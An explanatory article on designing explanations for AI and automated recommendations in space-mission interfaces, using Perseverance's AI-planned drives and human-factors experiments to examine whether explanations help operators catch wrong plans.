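# Explaining AI recommendations in mission interfaces so that operators check them

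## Recommendations in mission control and the operator's choice

A mission interface is the software people use to follow a spacecraft and plan what it will do next. Its users are rover drivers and flight controllers on Earth and, on crewed missions, the astronauts. For most of the history of spaceflight, these people drew up the plans and used software to check them. AI systems and other automated planners now propose plans too, such as a changed route for a rover. The interface presents each proposal as a recommendation, which a person, called the operator, may accept, alter or reject.

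Many interfaces show an explanation with the recommendation. An explanation here is anything that helps the operator judge the recommendation, such as the reasons for a route, the alternatives, the risky stretches or the system's past record. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the wider term transparency for how much of a system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes its display shows. Designers hope explanations lead operators to catch bad plans and keep good ones. Testing this requires some knowledge of how a mission works and a way to score the operator's choices.

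### Why planners settle a rover's route in advance

Earth and Mars are between 55 and 400 million kilometres apart, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes one way, according to *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026). A driver on Earth who saw a boulder in the camera image and ordered the rover to stop would be reacting to a scene that was already minutes old, and the order would take just as long to arrive. This delay rules out "joy-sticking", or steering the rover in real time, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates NASA's Mars rovers.

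In practice, sending commands and responding to the results takes far longer than the signal takes to travel. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team for Perseverance, the rover that landed in Jezero Crater in 2021, typically has at most one chance to send commands per sol, or Martian day. New pictures can affect the next plan only after they reach Earth and people study them.

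*Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) describes how teams plan at three levels: strategic plans with milestones two to three months out, a long-term plan for the next three to five sols, and a tactical plan that fixes every activity for the coming cycle. Scientists choose the observations, and engineers run simulations to see which ones fit, then turn the agreed plan into commands.

Rover planners, the operators for a drive, work in MobSketch, a program that shows the rover and the surrounding terrain in 3D. They sketch a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the software expands the sketch into commands. They also draw keep-out zones. The rover's onboard navigation software, AutoNav, measures the shape of the ground and can steer around a rock, but it can't recognise a sand trap with a harmless shape, so a person has to mark it. Once the commands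 have been simulated and checked, they go to the rover through NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of giant antennas in California, Australia and Spain.

The results come back later, sometimes too late for the next plan. At the start of each planning shift, an analyst checks the newest data for faults, wheels off the ground and hazards near the rover, then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for further driving. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes three sols in April 2022 when the previous drive's data arrived after the day's planning was over. The planners extended the route without knowing where the rover had stopped, so their plan had to work from any point along the earlier path, or from well off it. The rover covered almost 700 metres that way.

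This routine already includes automated planning. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) presents Crosscheck, an interface that displays a computer-generated schedule and explains why certain activities did not fit into it. Another tool, Caspian, lets rover planners see why the onboard software took one path over others. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* illustrates this with one of two drives from December 2025 for which a generative AI model planned the route.

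The operator's decision to accept a plan is therefore especially important. Onboard checks can halt a rover that meets trouble, but nobody on Earth can intervene during the drive. Rejecting a good plan may waste a sol of driving, but accepting a bad one may have much worse consequences. Verma and colleagues introduced hazard-avoidance driving through staged trials because a malfunction could irreversibly damage the rover.

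For lunar rovers, human review accounts for most of the delay in getting approval from the ground. A signal takes only about 1.3 seconds each way, but *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) budgets 308.5 seconds for approval, including 300 for the flight controller's review. An explanation that suits a Mars planner, who has a working shift to study a route, may be useless to a controller who has five minutes.

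### Right and wrong, accepted and rejected

Leave aside altered plans for a moment. A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Hit | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Operators over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong recommendation and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. Human-factors papers, such as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), call these errors misuse and disuse. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. An operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate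 of zero, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

Definitions vary a little between papers. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, count a hit only if the person accepts the right plan and correctly judges whether the information behind it was accurate. Their hit rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from experiments that score only the choice of plan.

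The table also fits laboratory experiments better than missions. In an experiment, the designer knows which plan is right, and the participant usually picks between Plan A and Plan B. A rover planner may move one waypoint and keep the rest, and it is not obvious which cell that change belongs in. The rover also never drives a rejected route, so if the route was fine, the team has lost a good drive and will probably never find out.

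### Sensitivity and response bias

If an operator accepts more recommendations after a display is redesigned, the operator may have become better at telling good plans from bad ones, or just more willing to accept any plan. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perceptual problems such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates these two possibilities. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account.

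In this theory, each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some right ones. The operator accepts any recommendation whose apparent soundness exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong recommendations, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point, where the distributions for right and wrong recommendations cross.

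Both come from two observable rates. Let H be the hit rate and F the rate at which the operator accepts wrong recommendations, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and larger proportions give larger values. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

An operator who accepts 90 percent of right recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones has z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.30) = −0.52. The sensitivity d′ is therefore 1.28 + 0.52, about 1.8, and the bias c is −(1.28 − 0.52)/2, about −0.38. An operator with a d′ of zero would accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. The negative c means this operator leans towards accepting. With the same d′ and no bias, the operator would accept about 82 percent of right recommendations and 18 percent of wrong ones.

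The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a drift in response bias, and remedies for that drift would not work if the inspectors were instead becoming less able to see faults.

Sensitivity can still mislead when read on its own. If the operator in the worked case accepted 95 percent of right plans and still accepted 30 percent of wrong ones, d′ would rise from 1.8 to about 2.2. The operator would be better at telling right plans from wrong ones overall, but would accept just as many wrong plans as before. When accepting a wrong plan is the most serious error for a mission, the correct rejection rate needs to be reported with d′.

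Another limit is that the measure is free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and simple accept-or-reject answers cannot show whether they do. The measure also has no finite value when an operator accepts no wrong plans, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. An operator with a hit rate of 0.90 who rejects all of ten wrong plans then scores a d′ of about 2.9, while one with the same hit rate who rejects all of 25 scores about 3.3. The scores differ only because the second operator saw more wrong plans.

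### Automation bias

People accept wrong advice partly because they let it replace their own checking. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier named this automation bias in the 1990s, in research on cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it.

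Skitka's simulated flight task mainly measured omission errors, by comparing students who had an automated aid with students who had none. The students with the aid also received six directives that the other instruments contradicted. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges, which were on the same screen and could be used to check it, were always accurate. On average, they still obeyed about four of the six directives.

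A planner can make both types of error with a recommended route. The planner may accept a waypoint on a slope that the terrain map plainly shows to be too steep, which is a commission error. Or the plan may lack a keep-out zone over a patch of loose sand, and the planner, seeing no mark there, may not check the terrain, which is an omission error. The planner could have challenged the waypoint because it was on the screen, but a missing zone leaves nothing there to challenge.

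Experience does not seem to prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found it in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The review links the bias to complacency, in which people pay less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. The review is older than today's AI systems, but its explanation depends on how people divide their attention, which has not changed. If the review is right, telling rover planners to be careful and adding a second reviewer are weak protections, which is a major reason to work on the interface.

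Checking takes time, so it would be unfair to treat all of this as carelessness. Gegoff and colleagues describe a line of theory in which it is adaptive to verify an aid less when its record is good. An operator who rechecked every detail of every plan would gain little from having a planner. But checking less also makes the operator more likely to miss an error on the rare occasion when a reliable system is wrong.

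Some writers use "automation bias" to mean over-reliance itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), for example, define it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Distinguishing the terms is more useful here, because over-reliance is an outcome that can occur even when an operator checks a recommendation diligently, if the check fails. Automation bias is one cause of that outcome, in which the operator either doesn't check the recommendation or gives the check no weight.

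### Selective acceptance and trust

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas acceptance is a decision about a particular plan, so an increase in operators' trust is not enough to show that an explanation works. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that reliance also depends on factors such as the risk of the decision and the person's skill at the task without help. Students in Skitka's study underestimated the accuracy of the aid's directives, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94, yet they still followed the false ones.

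More trust would help when a recommendation is right but hurt when it is wrong. A better aim is for the operator to accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, which Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give as a common definition of "appropriate reliance". They also explain why a rise in overall accuracy is poor evidence of such reliance. If the system is better at the task than the person, an explanation that merely persuades the person to defer to it will improve accuracy, even though the person is no longer overseeing the system.

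There are two claims to test. The first is that explanations help operators check recommendations. If so, operators should discriminate better between right and wrong recommendations and, above all, catch more of the wrong ones. The second is that the operator and system together make fewer errors as a result. In its weaker version, the team makes fewer errors than the same team would without explanations. In its stronger version, the team does better than either the person or the system alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance.

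Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are right, and an operator with a d′ of 1.8 has no bias toward accepting or rejecting them. That operator makes about 82 correct decisions and accepts four or five of the 25 wrong recommendations. Now add an explanation that makes the operator more willing to accept recommendations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, so that c falls to −0.38 and d′ stays the same. Correct decisions rise to 85, but the operator also accepts seven or eight of the wrong recommendations.

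The reverse case arises with a very accurate system. If 95 of 100 recommendations are right and the operator still rejects one right plan in ten, even an explanation that exposed all five wrong plans would leave the team with about 90 correct decisions, fewer than if the operator had accepted everything. Whether that outcome is worse depends on the consequences of each mistake, since no mission would treat a wasted sol and a lost rover as equal, as a simple count of errors does.

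## Working out which errors the operator has to catch

An explanation helps an operator reject a bad plan only if it shows what is wrong with the plan. The first design step is therefore to list the ways a recommendation could be wrong and the evidence that would reveal each fault. Without this list, the obvious choice is to show the system's reasoning, which can be sound even when the plan is wrong.

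A recommended rover route may be flawed for several reasons. The system may have lacked an input, such as a recent picture of the ground. It may have had the right data but miscalculated an effect, such as how far the wheels would slip on a slope. The route may be safe but miss an outcrop that the scientists wanted to photograph, because nobody had given the system that goal. Or the conditions may be outside those the system handles well. For example, AutoNav cannot recognise some sand traps, and the AI in some landing experiments failed in certain weather.

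The operator needs different evidence to catch each of these faults. A second program that redoes the calculation may reveal an arithmetic error, but it won't reveal what the map leaves out if it uses the same map. More terrain data won't reveal a missing goal. Unsuitable conditions are hard to detect from the plan itself, which may look as reliable as usual, so the operator has to know the system's limits from another source.

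### The first AI-planned drives on Mars

Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 show how a missing input can arise in practice. According to JPL, they were the first AI-planned drives on another world. JPL's engineers worked with the AI company Anthropic and used its Claude models, which can interpret images as well as text.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers collected data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude then identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples using images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and slope data from digital elevation models, which map the height of the ground.

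Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the route as commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for an earlier Mars mission. JPL's engineers ran these commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and found it needed only minor changes. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

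One of those changes came at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level camera images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images, and the rover drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had. Anthropic does not say which of the two drives this was or how far the drivers moved the route, so it is unclear whether Claude's original route would have endangered the rover. But sand is a serious hazard, and an earlier NASA rover, Spirit, got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

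If Claude had explained its choice at the corridor, it could have truthfully reported that the path ran between two areas of ripples and kept clear of both as they appeared from orbit. A driver who read only that would have had no reason to object. Claude's criticism of its own draft had the same weakness, because it relied on the same orbital images. A more useful display would have shown the driver that Claude planned the route without ground-level images, and would have put those images next to the corridor.

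### How JPL and Anthropic describe the data and the checks

JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description. It says that human planners combine pictures from space with pictures from the rover's own cameras, and that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that rover drivers set the start of the 10 December route themselves, using the rover's images of the surface ahead.

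JPL most likely meant the orbital images and slope data, which planners do use. But a driver who took "the same data" literally would have less reason to open the ground-level images, where the problem was. A list of a plan's inputs therefore also has to name the relevant data that were available but not used.

Outdated experience can also be a faulty input. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how changes to Perseverance's driving between September 2024 and December 2025 let it cross steep, fractured slopes with higher tolerances for tilt and slip. A planning system that learned from earlier drives might avoid slopes the rover can now climb. It would be worse if engineers tightened a limit and the system kept using the old one. To catch either error, the operator would need to see which limits the plan assumes.

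The two organisations also give different purposes for the simulation. JPL describes it as a way to make sure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic describes it as a way to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. One simulation can do both, but the checks catch different errors. A compatibility check finds commands that the software cannot carry out properly, whereas a position check might find a command whose effect was miscalculated, such as a turn that would bring a wheel too close to a rock.

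Neither check would find a ripple that was missing from the simulation's terrain model, and neither organisation describes that model. The figure of 500,000 counts variables, not hazards or test situations, and a simulation can track that many variables and still omit an important one.

As a further safeguard, the 10 December plan contained keep-in zones, and the rover's self-driving software could choose paths only inside them. As NASA describes them, the zones constrain the software during the drive, so they would not correct a waypoint that was already in the wrong place.

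The public accounts thus describe two checks, a simulation and a review by drivers who had independent images. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says that an explanation from Claude exposed a problem. JPL does present a tool called Caspian, but it uses data from the completed drive and explains the onboard software's choices, not why Claude put a waypoint in a particular place.

Both organisations wrote short pieces for the public, and the drivers may well have read some of Claude's reasoning even though neither piece mentions it. But the only correction Anthropic describes in any detail came from a better picture. That is a reason to give independent evidence at least as much screen space as the system's reasons.

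Two successful drives are little evidence of how often drivers would catch a bad route. Neither organisation reports how many waypoints the drivers changed, or mentions any seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations that testers insert on purpose. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but some of that saving would disappear if drivers had to repeat the whole terrain analysis to check the route. The method is also not yet routine. In October 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) described the team as still exploring generative AI for proposing routes.

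### Goals that take shape during planning

If Claude had planned a safe route to the wrong place, better images would not have helped. Goals are harder to supply than images because a mission team may not have settled them when planning starts. The evidence comes from *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, a study in which researchers at JPL and California State University, Northridge interviewed ten Mars operators for about ten hours in total. All ten had worked on Curiosity, the rover that landed before Perseverance, and six had worked on both. The researchers classed seven as veterans.

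The interviews were about how people plan and negotiate with one another. The researchers sorted the operators' remarks into three themes:

- About 40 percent concerned building bridges between scientists and engineers. One operator admitted, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication", and described putting a lot of thought into translating the science into intent.
- About 31 percent concerned efficiency, such as pointing out early that a plan used too much power, so that the team did not waste time on it.
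- About 28 percent concerned keeping everyone informed. One operator would hear two requests that sounded slightly contradictory and take them back to the team to clear up. Another recalled late news about the rover's condition that forced the team to drop an activity.

Scientists start with rough estimates of what they could observe and what resources they will have. They work out what they want by comparing and arguing about possible plans, and their intent becomes more precise as data arrive. According to the study, researchers in automated planning commonly assume instead that people can state their intent perfectly in advance. If the study is right, a system that relies on goals set at the start of a shift may produce an excellent plan for something the team no longer wants.

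Some of the relevant goals may not be written down anywhere. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2022) reports that missions do not currently record how goals relate to one another, such as which should give way when two conflict. Those relationships come out in team discussions. An interface can help by listing the goals and priorities behind a plan, in order, with the time of the last update, so that someone who took part in the discussion could notice if one is missing. Even a fluent explanation of how well the route serves the listed goals would not reveal the gap, because it would leave out the missing goal too.

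The interview study also proposes that operators will trust a system more if it analyses risks accurately, communicates them clearly and takes account of the wider mission. The researchers' inference is plausible, but they did not show the operators any AI recommendations, so we cannot learn from the interviews what would make operators trust one, let alone check it.

### Reconstructing decisions made on board

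Sometimes the operator sees a decision only after the spacecraft has acted on it. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a planner the rover already carries, which makes scheduling decisions on the spot. The operator can't reject these decisions, but has to judge whether they were sound before setting the next goals. At JPL, Castano and colleagues designed tools for making this judgment and tried them in a small user study.

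The setting was an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where long signal delays and short flybys would force a spacecraft to make many decisions on its own. Six people played mission staff over three days, four from JPL flight projects and two from the research team. The tools were click-through mock-ups that a facilitator operated at the participants' request.

Participants began with data showing an unexpected plume on Triton. A follow-up observation would conflict with the existing plan, and the plume might be gone by the next flyby, so they made the observation conditional: the spacecraft would photograph the plume only if its onboard detector found it again. In the scenario, the detector found it. The researchers had also added a camera reset, after which the spacecraft could photograph only the lower-priority feature from the existing plan. On the last day, the participants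 had to work out what had happened.

They did this mainly by comparing predictions with the returned data. Operators of a conventional spacecraft usually have one prediction to compare, because the spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands. An autonomous spacecraft might act in many acceptable ways, so the design used 10,000 simulated scenarios and grouped similar outcomes into clusters. Participants looked for predictions that matched what the spacecraft had done, then examined the remaining differences. One engineer thought that, before the full data arrived, operators could use the clusters to get some idea of what the onboard planner had chosen.

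The participants' comments are useful for deciding what to show:

- The autonomy engineer, whose role was to understand the onboard planner, relied on a timeline and its warning messages, and compared the messages with a plot of the spacecraft's resources as a "sanity check". Participants made less use of a diagram of how the tasks depended on one another.
- Some scientists wanted the detailed predictions sooner. The team had argued over which observations to give up, and only later learned of a 2 percent chance of getting all three.
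- Adding one observation cut the likelihood of another from almost 100 percent to 70 percent, and the scientist who lost out felt that the change had compromised the original observation. Some scientists also found such figures rather arbitrary, since the models described parts of the solar system that people know little about.

Participants generally completed their tasks with the tools. But the study had no comparison group and measured no error rates, and a third of the participants already knew the scenario. The camera reset resembled a seeded error, but the paper does not report how many participants diagnosed it correctly. The study is better evidence of what operators ask for than of whether getting it reduces their mistakes.

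Castano and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which the onboard detector reports no plume. There may be no plume, or the detection threshold may be too high. Sending every image to Earth would use too much bandwidth, so they propose software that weighs these possibilities using the detector's error rates and its results over many observations.

To see why the pattern matters, suppose that a working detector would report a plume on 40 percent of passes, that a badly set one never would, and that operators initially put the chance of a bad setting at 5 percent. After one pass without a detection, that chance rises only to about 8 percent:

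$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 0.08$$

After ten such passes, assuming they are independent, the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and the chance of a bad setting is about 90 percent. Explaining any single result would give the operator little reason to suspect the detector.

Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) warn in a follow-up paper, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, that an onboard planner can also mask a failing subsystem by planning around it. If a battery holds less charge than it should, the planner may postpone a task. "Not enough energy" would then be a correct explanation, but the operator would also need to see how much energy the spacecraft should have had. They report that a multi-day simulation with spacecraft operators "largely validated" the tools, but they give no error rates either.

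Each kind of fault therefore needs something different on the screen.

| Kind of fault | What the interface must show |
|---|---|
| An input the system lacked | The data behind the plan, with dates, and any relevant data left out, placed beside the part of the plan they affect |
| A miscalculated effect | Results from a separate simulation, the assumptions it shares with the planner and, afterwards, predictions beside what happened |
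| A goal it did not know | The goals and priorities behind the plan, in order, with the time of the last update |
| Conditions outside those it handles well | The conditions in which the system is known to do badly, and whether any of them apply now |

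## Showing how the recommendation was reached

Once designers know which faults an operator has to catch, they must decide how much of the system's working to show on screen. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Eight of them used displays based on the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model.

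Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness is the human-factors term for knowing what is going on around you. A theory from the 1990s divides it into perceiving things, understanding them and predicting what they will do. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft, works out from their positions what they are trying to do, and judges whether they will attack. Chen and colleagues used the same division to sort what a display can show about an automated system.

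### Three levels of transparency

The SAT model's levels cover what the system recommends, why, and what outcome it predicts. For a changed rover route, they might look like this.

| Level | What it covers | What a rover planner might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and proposed action | The new route drawn beside the old one, the rover's position, and the outcrop it is meant to reach |
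| 2 | The reasoning, and the limits the system took into account | The sand patch that ruled out the old route, the maximum tilt allowed, and the images used |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | Expected driving time, wheel slip and remaining energy, with a wider band around the path where the rover's position is less certain |

Chen and colleagues describe several designs that show such information visually. In one, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon the vehicle could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can then quickly see why the system did not recommend the nearest vehicle.

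An interface does not always have to show every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They also do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows a system to be unreliable ought to lower trust in it.

Level 1 can help operators spot a missing goal, and Level 3 can help them spot a miscalculated effect. Chen and colleagues describe a robot vehicle for infantry squads whose Level 2 display shows what information the robot lacks. For example, a phone mast icon on the map means that the robot needs more data on signal strength there. A similar icon at Perseverance's sand corridor could have read "no ground-level images", though such warnings work only for gaps that the designers anticipated.

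Showing operators more levels of information does not guarantee that they understand more. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated version of this robot as it passed hazards on a fixed path. One group saw the robot's current status, another also saw its reasoning, and a third saw its projections and their uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about the situation, but with about 15 students in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The students also had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the study provides little evidence about whether the added information helps operators catch bad ones.

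### An uncrewed-vehicle task with visible mistakes

Researchers at the University of Western Australia use a task that does test this. The participant has 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. The vehicles may travel by air, land or water. An automated aid called the Recommender labels its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B.

The right choice depends on three capabilities: how long the vehicle takes to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it uses. Lower is better for all three. Their weights vary by mission, such as 80, 10 and 10 percent, or 45, 45 and 10. Environmental factors such as rain change some of the values. Four factors appear as symbols on the map, but only those on a vehicle's path count, and each mission has one to three of these.

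Tatasciore and colleagues compared two displays. The basic one was a table showing how much weight the Recommender gave each capability, which corresponds roughly to Level 1. The fuller one covered all three levels. It also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each capability, and added three bar graphs of the calculations. Symbols above the bars showed any factors the Recommender had included, with the amount each had added or subtracted. A green border marked the better vehicle's bar.

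Suppose arrival time carries 80 percent of the weight. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and Vehicle 2 would take 25, but rain on Vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the better choice. If the Recommender misses the rain, it recommends Vehicle 1. With the basic display, the participant has to work through the mission to find the mistake. The fuller display shows a bar of 20 for Vehicle 1 with no rain symbol above it, even though the map shows rain on its path. If the Recommender had instead miscalculated the effect of the rain, the symbol would appear with the wrong number beside it.

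Finding a mistake is not enough to justify rejecting the plan. If the rain added only three minutes, Vehicle 1 would still arrive first, and the recommendation would be correct despite the omission. The researchers put harmless mistakes like this into 10 percent of the correct recommendations, so that participants could not simply choose Plan B whenever they saw a mistake.

These conditions favoured catching errors. In both displays, the map and a list of alerts gave participants independent evidence, and the fuller display let them compare it directly with the Recommender's working. They had learned in training that the Recommender was only "reasonably reliable", and they found out after every mission whether it had been right, whereas a rover planner waits much longer for feedback.

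### Fewer good plans rejected, about as many bad ones accepted

In the experiment, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, 100 with the basic display and 100 with the fuller one. About half started with the basic display. The Recommender was right 75 percent of the time. Sixty-seven of the students saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. The other 64 saw no ratings, so their results give the simplest comparison of the two displays.

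| Students without confidence ratings | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The paper's summary of hit rates across all 131 students reverses the results for the two displays. This looks like a mistake, because the text, the statistical tests and the figures for each group all show a higher hit rate with the fuller display.

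The improvement in d′ with the fuller display came almost entirely from hits, and participants leaned further towards agreeing. The one-point difference in correct rejections was not statistically significant, so the rise in d′ does not by itself show that the display made participants better at checking. They also decided faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the Recommender more.

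Counting errors makes the imbalance clearer. Of every 100 recommendations, 75 were right and 25 were wrong. With the basic display, participants rejected 15 percent of the right ones and accepted 28 percent of the wrong ones:

$$75 \times 0.15 + 25 \times 0.28 = 11.25 + 7 = 18.25$$

With the fuller display, those rates fell to 9 and 27 percent:

$$75 \times 0.09 + 25 \times 0.27 = 6.75 + 6.75 = 13.5$$

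The fuller display therefore prevented almost five errors per 100 missions, but only a quarter of one error was an accepted wrong plan. The other 4.5 were right plans that participants would otherwise have turned down. (A mission on which time ran out also counted as an error.)

How much the fuller display helps depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If both kinds are equally harmful, it reduces the total harm by 26 percent. If accepting a wrong plan is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the reduction is about 9 percent, and at a hundred times it is about 4 percent. Even those smaller reductions assume that the difference in correct rejections is real. A pooled analysis of the Western Australia experiments is a better guide to such a small difference than any single experiment.

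The experiment also offers a rough test of whether the students and the Recommender did better together than either did alone. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose correctly 84 percent of the time. With the Recommender, they were right on about 82 percent of missions using the basic display and 86.5 percent using the fuller one. The Recommender alone would have been right on 75 percent. The students may therefore have done slightly worse with the basic display than with no aid, while the fuller display may have helped them do better than either they or the Recommender did alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the practice missions were few and came first.

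The layout may partly explain why the bar graphs helped people keep good plans but not catch bad ones. The green borders and scores quickly confirm a correct recommendation, but they often support a wrong one too, because they come from the same faulty calculation. A participant who starts with the graphs sees a tidy case for Plan A. To notice a missing rain symbol, the participant has to start with the map and look for each relevant factor in the graphs. The experiment did not record where people looked, so this is a guess, but it fits what is known about omission errors.

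If the guess is right, an interface should do the matching itself. It could list every relevant factor from the map and mark those the system did not use. Operators would then see what the system had left out, at least for factors that some other source had recorded. Rover planners could get a similar list comparing the hazards their colleagues have marked with those the route planner took into account.

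The pattern does not seem to be a chance result from one group of students. Tatasciore and colleagues report that two of their earlier experiments with uncrewed vehicles also found better sensitivity, mostly from more hits, and a stronger tendency to agree. It is less clear how well the results apply to experts doing several jobs at once. Studies of experts in settings such as nuclear control rooms and ship navigation have generally found that transparency improves performance, but those experts were often supervising a system, not judging one isolated recommendation after another. It is also unclear which part of the fuller display helped, because the experiment introduced the reasoning and the projections together. Later work with the same task, including *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, lets participants choose how much detail they see.

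### Confidence ratings moved the threshold

A confidence rating seems like a good way to tell people when to check the bar graphs, and the ratings in this experiment were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 50 recommendations were labeled "highly confident", and 45 of them were right. The other 50 were labeled "somewhat confident", and 30 of them were right. Participants learned in training that the labels meant recommendations were right 90 and 60 percent of the time.

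The ratings made no overall difference. Averaged over both displays, students who saw the ratings had a hit rate of 0.89 and a correct rejection rate of 0.72, compared with 0.88 and 0.73 for students who did not. Decision time, workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

This was not because participants ignored the labels. Among those who saw them, the high rating went with more agreement and the low rating with less:

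| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |

Sensitivity did not change significantly, so the ratings shifted participants' threshold for accepting a plan without making them better at judging plans. Participants accepted 36 percent of the wrong plans with a high rating and 26 percent of those with a low rating. Each block had five wrong plans rated high and 20 rated low, so participants accepted about seven wrong plans per 100 missions, much the same as without ratings.

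With the fuller display, participants who saw a low rating correctly rejected more bad plans than those who saw a high one, but they also accepted a smaller share of the good plans (a hit rate of 0.89 against 0.93). The basic display had produced the same pattern. The researchers had thought that combining the ratings with the bar graphs might raise both hits and correct rejections, because a low rating would prompt people to look closely and the graphs would show them what was wrong.

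Tatasciore and colleagues discuss an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter that had a better result with pilots deciding how to respond to ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw a changing confidence level were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right just 25 percent of the time. Some pilots rejected all of it, which worked well on average but meant discarding the advice that was right. The same strategy would have failed in the Western Australian study, where a recommendation with a low rating was still more likely to be right than wrong.

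Real confidence ratings also can't account for evidence the system never received. For example, a rating based only on orbital images would not have reflected what the ground-level images showed at Perseverance's sand corridor. The operator could therefore get the strongest encouragement to accept a plan when it is based on incomplete data.

### Why other experiments disagree

Taken together, the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed suggest that transparency helps when people respond to a system's proposals. But the results differ between experiments on how transparency affects the acceptance of wrong plans.

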